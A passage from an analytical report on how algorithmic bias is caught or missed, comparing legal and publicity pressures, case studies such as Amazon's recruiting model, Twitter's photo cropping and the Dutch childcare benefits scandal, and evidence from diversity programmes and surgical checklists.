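Among the outside pressures, the evidence is strongest for the law, because of the contrast between Meta's housing adverts and its adverts for jobs and credit. But the kind of legal requirement matters. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group, Meta agreed to restrict the tools advertisers use to choose an audience, but later testing found that the revised tools still produced biased audiences. The 2022 settlement set a target for the result, and the variance fell. New York's audit law sets no such target and has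 little enforcement.

Publicity probably caused much of the improvement in the face products, since no law required the companies to fix them. Publicity was also cheap, but its effect depends on competition and reputation. Microsoft wouldn't want customers to see it ranked below IBM, but a little-known supplier of hospital software has less to lose from bad press. Amazon, which the first audit didn't name, still had a large error gap after that audit made the problem well known, so publicity about an industry may have little effect on companies that an audit leaves out.

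There are too few cases to say how often any of these pressures succeeds. Three face products, one family of health algorithms and one advertising system are not a random sample, and researchers have more reason to return to a product when its maker has announced a fix. Suppose they audit 50 products and five companies fix theirs. If researchers measure only those five again, the published success rate will be 100%, although the true rate is 10%. Companies add to this bias by publicising good results, as Meta did in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) when Guidehouse first verified that VRS had met its targets.

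Fixes also need to be measured more than once. Raji and Buolamwini tested the new face products only a few months after their release, and a later update could have brought the errors back. Meta's system has a longer record, but as of January 2025 the latest reviewer's report listed on the Justice Department's case page was the fifth, which covers the period to August 2024. Court oversight was due to end in June 2026. Comparing housing adverts from before and after that date, using the paired method of Imana and colleagues, would show whether the improvement lasts once no court requires it.

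## Case reports of organisations that caught or missed bias

Outsiders found the bias in face analysis, patient selection and housing adverts. Journalists and official investigators have also reconstructed what happened inside several organisations, sometimes from internal emails and memos. Their accounts seldom include before-and-after measurements, but they can show how far a concern gets and who stops it. The cases can be compared by asking who first noticed the problem, how the concern was passed on, who made the decision, and what happened to the people affected.

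### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They also favoured CVs with verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

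By 2015 Amazon's specialists knew that its hiring models were rating men and women differently for technical jobs. There is no record of whether someone noticed this by chance or ran a test that the company required, so the discovery can't be credited to either individual judgement or an organisational control.

Amazon's team made the models neutral to the terms it had found. This was a weak repair because each model recognised about 50,000 terms, and other terms could still stand in for an applicant's sex. Executives lost hope in the project and had disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias was not their only reason, since the models also often recommended unqualified people and produced results that were close to random. The case therefore doesn't show whether Amazon would have given up a biased but useful model.

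The effect on applicants is also unclear. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, which Amazon didn't dispute. Some women may therefore have missed out on jobs, but nobody has published an estimate of how many.

### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine learning model to crop photographs for previews. The model predicted which point in a picture people would look at first, and the software cropped around that point. In September 2020 users posted examples in which the software had cropped around a white face rather than a Black face in the same picture.

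Twitter had tested for exactly this before release. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff had joined pairs of faces from different groups into one picture, run 200 trials for each pair of groups, and found no bias. After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran 10,000 trials per pair with a new set of photographs. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from an even split, which work out as follows:

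| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

Twitter had a control, but its first test was too small and was likely to miss a real bias. With 200 trials, chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way, so the test would have missed a 54% preference about four times in five and a 58% preference about four times in ten. With 10,000 trials, the margin is one point.

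The users' evidence was no better statistically. One user ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the model favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model responds to contrast, which would explain both results. Most of their own pictures had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The complaints were still useful, because they got Twitter to run a proper test.

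Yee and colleagues recommended dropping the automatic crop instead of adjusting it, because equal rates would still have left users unable to choose how they appeared. The crop also magnified tiny differences because it used only the highest-scoring point, so it would choose a face that scored 0.51 over one that scored 0.50 every time anyone posted the picture. In May 2021 Twitter announced that its iPhone and Android apps now showed standard-shaped photos in full. The study probably wasn't the only cause, since Twitter had said in October 2020, before the results, that it was working to rely less on automatic cropping.

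Removing the model ended the disparity for those photographs. Few documented fixes reach the top of the ladder of outcomes so clearly, though the harm in this case was smaller than the loss of a job or benefit.

Two of the three researchers belonged to a team that Twitter had set up to audit its algorithms. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off all but one of the team's members, according to a former member quoted by Gizmodo (2022). *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reported that about half of Twitter's 7,500 staff lost their jobs at the same time.

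The layoffs didn't undo the decision about cropping, because showing a whole photograph requires no ongoing monitoring, but they ended the team's work on other questions, such as which tweets Twitter's algorithms amplify. Other companies were cutting similar teams, including Microsoft's ethics and society team and Meta's responsible innovation team (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Both companies said they had moved such work into their product teams, which may have given the specialists more inside knowledge but somewhat less independence.

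### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a biased algorithm and an internal warning that managers didn't follow, but the warning wasn't about the algorithm. Parents in the Netherlands can claim help with childcare costs from Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax authority. Until late 2019, its staff applied the rules so strictly that a parent could lose the benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many parents also had to repay large sums.

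In late 2016 a manager asked Palmen, the division's coordinator for legal and technical matters, to look at the file on CAF-11, an anti-fraud investigation of one childminding agency and the parents who used it. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State, a high administrative court, rejected the tax authority's appeal in one of those parents' cases. Two days later Palmen wrote a memo recommending that Toeslagen accept the parents' complaints and compensate them.

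PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, traces what happened next. The division's management team discussed the memo at an away day on 14 March. It set up one group to improve how the division handled such investigations and another to negotiate with a lawyer representing some of the parents. The talks failed. Toeslagen insisted that parents hand over evidence before it paid any compensation. The lawyer objected that demands for evidence had caused many of the problems, and wanted one settlement for all the clients.

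The managers therefore heard the warning within days and took some action, but they kept the requirement that stopped the parents from being paid. The memo had no date, sender or addressee, and nobody filed it with the papers of the team's regular meetings. PwC found no sign that it left Toeslagen before June 2019. Parliament first received a copy, with parts blacked out, in October 2020. In a letter that year, the Belastingdienst, the tax authority, admitted that critical signals from staff had received attention far too late.

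Palmen had noticed the problem, worked out a remedy and told the right managers, so better judgement on her part could hardly have helped. But those managers ran the division that had made the mistake. If a rule had sent such warnings outside the division, hers would have reached people with less to lose by admitting the mistake.

The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, told parliament in a letter that Toeslagen used a risk model from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose applications for manual checks. Each month the model gave new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score but was never enough by itself to trigger a check.

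A check could delay a new benefit by months, and it exposed the applicant to the strict rules. The staff who did the checks didn't know the score or why the model had picked that person. This kept the score from influencing them, but left them little chance to notice a pattern in whom the model picked.

According to a second letter, from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), staff checked about 79,000 people in this way between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which indicates how long they have lived in the country, so removing nationality alone would have left a substitute for it in the model.

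The letter also corrected an earlier statement to parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. Toeslagen had added the model's risk scores to the files of a team that helped decide when to open such investigations. CAF-11 itself began with reports from a municipal health service, not with the model. The model influenced who came under scrutiny, but most of the harm came from rules that people applied.

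The earliest known warning about the model came from outside Toeslagen in 2013, when the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After Toeslagen explained it, the deputy ombudsman replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Toeslagen could have tested this by comparing the people it checked with all applicants, but did so only later. It kept the indicator in the childcare model until October 2018, and removed it then because it no longer predicted errors well.

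The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, opened an inquiry after receiving a tip in April 2017 about the use of dual nationality. In July 2020 it found the use of the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory, and Toeslagen permanently shut down the model that month. The authority later fined the finance minister. Toeslagen approved the model's data protection assessment only in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

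The government has since apologised and set up a compensation programme. In April 2022 it was still considering whether people should receive anything for having been selected by the model. RTL Nieuws has also reported complaints from lawyers that parents don't receive the documents behind the decisions in their cases.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department had many of the controls that Toeslagen lacked. From 2021 the city developed Smart Check, a model that identified welfare applications for further investigation. It described the model in a public register of algorithms. The model used 15 pieces of information about each application, and an employee checked its results. The city had analysed the model for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. It also committed to deciding after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

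In 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had given the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it assessed real applicants. An early version was biased, so the city revised it. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* adds that the city consulted stakeholders and reweighted the training data. It says the model at first unfairly singled out migrants and men, and later Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports a bias against women in the pilot, but says the pilot's biases had remained after the revision.

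A correction can reverse a bias if new applicants differ from those in the old data. In this invented example, the correction lowers one group's rate of wrongful flags by five points and raises the other's by five:

| Share of honest applicants whom the model flags | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Old data, before correction | 20% | 10% |
| Old data, after correction | 15% | 15% |
| Pilot, if the city had made no correction | 14% | 12% |
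| Pilot, with the correction | 9% | 17% |

The correction completely removes the gap in the old data. In the pilot, the gap before correction is only two points, so the same correction creates an eight-point gap in the other direction. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, but the possibility is a good reason to test a corrected model on new cases.

The city stopped because its own pilot showed that the model was neither fair nor effective. It had already planned to make a decision at that point, so no employee had to push for one. Some applicants in the pilot probably went through needless investigations, but the city limited the harm to a trial, whereas Toeslagen had used its model for more than six years. Abandoning Smart Check didn't make the older process fair, since the employees who choose applications to investigate can be biased too.

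### Meta's product risk review

Meta has changed a control although no particular bias had come to light. For years, staff at Meta reviewed new features for risks to privacy, children and the quality of information, and a product team couldn't release an update until the reviewers approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

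Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision and a list of requirements from an AI system. The team itself then confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them. However, the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

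Current and former employees took their concerns to the press, several anonymously for fear of retaliation. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked the system.

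In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk teams, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that AI now usually does the first pass of a risk review, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious risks. The system also looks for problems while engineers are still writing code, earlier than most human reviewers could. Protti says the results are clear but gives no figures on how many problems the system finds or misses.

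An audit after release protects users less than approval before it. Protti says there are tens of thousands of reviews a year. If the system decided 27,000 out of 30,000 and wrongly approved 1% of those, that would be 270 mistakes. A later staff audit of a random tenth of its decisions would find about 27 of them, all in products that people may already be using. Human reviewers would also have made mistakes, perhaps more, so Meta would need to publish error rates for both processes to show which is safer.

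Neither NPR's report nor Protti's article lists algorithmic bias among the risks the review looks for. Bias may come up as a legal requirement, as it did with Meta's housing adverts, but even the old process may not have caught much of it. The effect of the change on bias is therefore unknown.

### The cases compared

| Case | Individual warning | Organisational control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
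| Amazon | Strong, if the specialists found the bias unprompted | None reported, apart from executives' power to end the project | Project ended; effect on applicants unknown |
| Twitter | Strong, from users and then from internal researchers | Weak before release; an audit team later, which new management cut | Model removed for standard photographs |
| Dutch benefits | Strong on CAF-11, but not about the model | Weak: managers could decline the advice, and nobody tested the model's overall effect in time | Years of harm, then compensation |
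| Amsterdam | Not prominent in published accounts | Strong: bias tests, outside advice and a pilot with a planned decision | Model abandoned after the pilot |
| Meta | Moderate: staff objected to the change | Weaker before release, though possibly more consistent | Unknown |

Palmen's memo was the clearest warning from an individual, yet it came in the case with the worst outcome. The organisation with the strongest control contained the harm best. This pattern favours controls, but the five cases differ in many other ways. Amazon, Twitter and Amsterdam also had little to lose by giving up their models, because Amazon's barely worked, Twitter's only cropped photographs, and Amsterdam's had failed at its main task. Toeslagen, by contrast, would have had to pay compensation and admit that it had treated parents unlawfully. None of these cases shows a control stopping a product that was biased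 but profitable.

### Which cases become public

A single case report can refute a claim that something never happens. Amazon's specialists found a bias in their own models, which shows that builders sometimes notice their own mistakes. Testing before release is not always enough, since Twitter's first test missed a bias. A detailed report can also explain how something happened when a survey would not, for example that later searches failed to find a memo because nobody had filed it.

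Case reports can't show how often organisations catch or miss bias, because biases that engineers quietly fix or that nobody finds go unreported. The public knows that Amazon caught bias in its own model only because five people spoke to Reuters anonymously. There may be many similar cases that never became public.

Organisations with good controls may look worse than those without, because they keep records that journalists can request. So much is known about Amsterdam's failure because of the city's openness. The figures below are invented.

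| | Organisations that test and keep records | Organisations that do neither |
|---|---|---|
| Biased products in development | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed before release | 80 | 20 |
| Released with the bias | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a released bias becomes public | 50% | 5% |
| Public failures | 10 | 4 |

A newspaper reader would read about ten failures at careful organisations and four at careless ones, even though the careless ones released four times as many biased products.

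Organisations could supply the missing figures from their own records. They would have to log every bias found before release, and record whether it was found through a required test or someone's own curiosity and what happened next. Comparing that log with the biases found after release would give a rough idea of how many each method catches, though it would leave out those that nobody ever finds.

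## Evidence from workplace diversity programmes and surgical checklists

Hospitals record every death after an operation, and US companies with more than 100 employees must report the race and sex of their staff to the government each year. Researchers have used these records to test controls on a scale that nobody has managed for machine-learning teams. Studies of diversity programmes compare educating individuals with making someone responsible for results. Studies of surgical checklists show what can happen when a control spreads from a few committed hospitals to a whole province.

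### Seven programmes at 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They took the make-up of each workforce from the workplace's annual reports to the EEOC, and asked a human resources manager when the workplace had started or stopped each of seven programmes.

Diversity training and evaluations that grade managers on diversity target managers' own biases. Networking and mentoring give women and minority staff useful contacts. The other three programmes assign responsibility. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals and usually puts an officer in charge of them, while a committee or full-time diversity staff monitor progress and look for remedies.

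Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, and allowed for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. This fixed-effects analysis controls for lasting differences between employers, such as one firm having always promoted more women than another. They also adjusted for changes in workplace size, the local labour force, lawsuits and many other factors.

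The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belongs to each group. A dash means the change could easily be due to chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
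| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |

Odds are a group's share divided by everyone else's share. White women held 23% of management jobs in the average workplace that set up a committee, so their odds were 0.23/0.77, or 0.30. A 19% rise takes the odds to 0.36, or a share of about 26%. Black women's share rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, or four more per 1,000 managers.

Based on the published standard errors, the 95% intervals for the committee's effect are 13% to 26% for white women, 22% to 34% for Black women and 7% to 18% for Black men. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the intervals don't account for employers choosing their own programmes.

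Responsibility also changed the effect of training, though less consistently. In workplaces that had a plan, a committee or diversity staff, training raised white women's odds by about 7%. It had no clear effect on them elsewhere, and the extra benefit for Black women and Black men was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The effect of training differed more between federal contractors, which the government requires to take affirmative action, and other employers. Among contractors, white women's odds rose by 11% after training and Black men's by 9%. At other employers, white women's odds fell by 9% and Black women's by 11%.

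Kalev and colleagues attribute this pattern to decoupling. Managers who are busy meeting production targets will neglect diversity if everyone shares responsibility for it and nobody has it as their main job.

An employer that sets up a committee may have decided to promote more women anyway. The results held when the researchers looked only at employers that eventually adopted a given programme, and when they allowed for events two or three years before adoption that might have prompted both the programme and the promotions. These checks help, but they can't rule out other causes, such as a new chief executive who appoints a committee and promotes more women in the same year. Less committed employers may also prefer training, which they can point to in court, and this would make training look less effective than it is.

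### Rules that backfire

Later work by the same group is less encouraging about controls. In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) studied 816 workplaces over the same period and found that rules limiting managers' discretion, including compulsory job tests, performance ratings and grievance procedures, had either no effect or a harmful one. Where nobody monitored the results, job tests reduced the share of managers from every under-represented group, by between 10% for white women and 17% for Hispanic women. These losses disappeared in workplaces with a federal contract and, for all groups except Black men and Black women, in workplaces with a diversity manager.

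Dobbin and colleagues think managers resent such rules and find ways round them. They cite a meatpacking company in the 1950s where white managers told Black workers that they had failed tests nobody had scored, and promoted white workers without testing them. But the researchers' own data didn't show managers' motives. A biased test would also keep people out even if managers applied it faithfully.

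Programmes that asked managers to help did better. Targeted recruitment of minorities, often through visits to historically Black colleges, raised the share of management jobs held by Black men and by Black women by about 9% each. The evidence therefore favours giving people responsibility and checking the results, rather than simply taking decisions away from them.

The effect of training also depends on its content. *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2024) extended the data to 2015 and separated training about avoiding lawsuits from training about managing a diverse team. Legal training reduced the share of managers who were white women by 12%, Black women by 14% and Black men by 5%. Training in managing a diverse team raised the share of Black men by 10% and Hispanic men by 14%. About three-quarters of firms that trained managers used legal training.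 Legal training could still strengthen the effect of a diversity task force or diversity manager.

Kalev and Dobbin also cite a 2019 analysis of 492 studies with nearly 90,000 participants. Training slightly reduced unconscious bias for a short time, but it didn't reduce discrimination. Workplace safety training also has a mixed record. In a survey of 80 programmes, 25 changed behaviour and 17 reduced injuries.

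Newer research suggests that training can change decisions. Raconteur's *How behaviourally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* reports a field study of 13,000 hiring managers, published in *Science*. The study found that small changes to how a firm delivered its training led to more diverse hiring. A consultancy led the research with academics from Exeter and Harvard. The result concerns hiring decisions, so it is better evidence than a survey of attitudes.

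Most of the evidence for responsibility structures comes from one group of researchers using overlapping data. Dobbin describes a similar pattern among university staff on *Room to Explore*, a podcast from the Dutch research institute NIAS, but a separate team would be more likely to find a mistake in the method. Outcomes such as the share of managers who are Black are also only rough measures of discrimination. That share can rise because a firm opened an office in a different city, and it doesn't show whether the firm treats equally qualified candidates alike.

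Many US employers have since cut their diversity programmes. Dobbin (2025), in *Achieve DEI Goals Without DEI Programs*, says that many management practices that firms adopt to improve performance also increase diversity, without provoking the same backlash. Representative test data could have a similar advantage in machine learning, since even a team that cares only about accuracy has a reason to want them.

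### The checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. The team goes through them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania.

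*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar comparison, made after the province required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. The data covered more than 215,000 operations in 101 hospitals.

| | Before | After | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
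| Complications, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% | −4.0 (−5.3 to −2.7) |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | −0.06 (−0.13 to +0.01) |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% | −0.04 (−0.19 to +0.11) |

The intervals are approximate calculations from the published rates. Haynes and colleagues instead reported P values of 0.003 for deaths and below 0.001 for complications, which means that chance alone would rarely produce such large falls.

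The reason patients did better is less clear. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Staff gave antibiotics at the right time in 83% of the operations that needed them, up from 56%, partly because three hospitals changed where they gave the drugs. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients who received all six steps stayed at 94%.

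The checklist also required team members to introduce themselves and discuss the operation, which may have made it easier to speak up. Complications may instead have fallen because staff worked more carefully when they knew they were being studied. They fell whether or not a researcher was in the room, but everyone knew about the project either way.

### Why Ontario's results were different

The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The odds of death after its introduction were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.03. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But a halving of deaths, as in the eight hospitals, is well outside the interval.

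Ontario also had less room to improve, because about 60% of its operations were day cases and a fifth were on eyes. In the four hospitals in richer countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance (P = 0.18). The two studies' findings on deaths therefore differ less than their headline results suggest. Their findings on complications differ more clearly, with the rate falling from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals and hardly changing in Ontario. Part of that difference may come from measurement, because Ontario's administrative records can miss complications that a trained data collector would notice.

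Another explanation is that Ontario's staff didn't really use the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 onwards, but a member of their own staff usually decided whether a team had completed it. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted these figures in an editorial published with the study. The province didn't require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with some kind of education or special effort.

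Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were:

- 0.23 times as high when staff completed the list (95% interval 0.16 to 0.33)
- 1.16 times as high when they completed part of it (0.95 to 1.41)
- 1.57 times as high when they didn't complete it (1.31 to 1.89)

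Staff may skip the list when a patient is in immediate danger, so this is weaker evidence for using it faithfully than it looks. Suppose the list has no effect, and that patients die after 1% of 1,000 routine operations and 5% of 1,000 emergency operations. If staff complete the list for 90% of the routine operations and 30% of the emergencies, 2% of patients with a completed list die, compared with 4.5% of the others. Urbach and colleagues agree that this kind of selection probably explains much of the apparent harm from skipping the list. A company that compares teams with complete and incomplete fairness checklists would face the same problem, because a team with time to finish the checklist probably also has time to test its model.

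Selective publication may also exaggerate the checklist's benefits. Among 101 Ontario hospitals, complications fell significantly in six and rose significantly in three. If the checklist had no effect, chance would produce about five significant changes, split roughly evenly between improvements and deteriorations. If only the six hospitals where complications fell had published their results, the checklist would have seemed a clear success.

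Some people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions in a response published by Longwoods. They worried that the study would harm patients by discouraging use of the checklist. They knew the programme well but also had a stake in its reputation. A reasonable reading is that the checklist can help when a hospital wants it, has a local leader and changes how its teams work, but that a legal duty to report its use doesn't reliably create those conditions.

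### How far the comparisons hold

Both fields differ from machine learning in ways that affect which lessons carry over.

| | Choosing a manager | A surgical step | Choosing what a model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Many times a year in a large firm | At every operation | Perhaps once in a product's life |
| Who can see it | Colleagues, and anyone who counts the results | The whole team in the room | Often only a few engineers |
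| Is the right action known? | Partly | Usually | Often not |
| When the results appear | In yearly staff figures | Mostly within 30 days | Possibly never, unless someone measures them |

A surgical checklist mainly reminds people to do what they already know how to do. Some machine-learning tasks are similar, such as testing every new version on each group of users, and a short list could well prevent people from forgetting them. Label choice is different, because a team can truthfully tick "we have checked the label" without realising that it chose a poor one. The 19-item format and the large fall in complications are therefore not good guides to what a checklist would achieve for label choice.

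The pause required by a surgical checklist may transfer to product development better than the items on the list. Surgical teams stop before the first cut, when they can still correct a mistake easily. A product team could stop before it collects data, as projects under Stanford's ethics review must, and an outsider might then ask a question that wasn't on any list.

The case for assigning responsibility probably applies to algorithmic bias too, because a rare decision is even easier to overlook than a frequent one. But a committee on algorithmic bias has fewer decisions to learn from than a diversity committee, which can review hundreds of hiring decisions. It also needs someone who understands the data, whereas members of a diversity committee can recognise an under-represented group without technical training. The diversity studies are about who gets management jobs, so they give no reason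 to expect a more diverse team to write less biased code, and the engineers' trial did not find that more diverse teams did so.

The risk of resistance applies only partly to controls on algorithmic bias. A manager can ignore a test result to promote a friend, whereas a finished model applies the same rules to everyone, and an auditor can rerun it on new cases. Engineers can still get round a control by picking a convenient metric or test set. But they may have less reason than managers to resent it, because a release gate doesn't limit their choice of colleagues, and the engineers who obeyed their company's lawyers spoke warmly of those lawyers.

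Ontario's experience with self-reported compliance applies directly to fairness checklists. A company that announces that 99% of its teams completed a checklist has shown only that the teams reported completing it. It would learn more by having someone outside those teams retest a random sample of products and comparing the disparities with those measured before the checklist was introduced.

Even then, a single company would struggle to tell whether the control worked, because it releases far fewer products than a hospital performs operations. Suppose a control halves the share of products released with a serious bias, from 20% to 10%. Researchers would need about 200 products with the control and 200 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A company that releases ten products a year would take 40 years to supply them, but 20 such companies could do it in two years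 by pooling their results.
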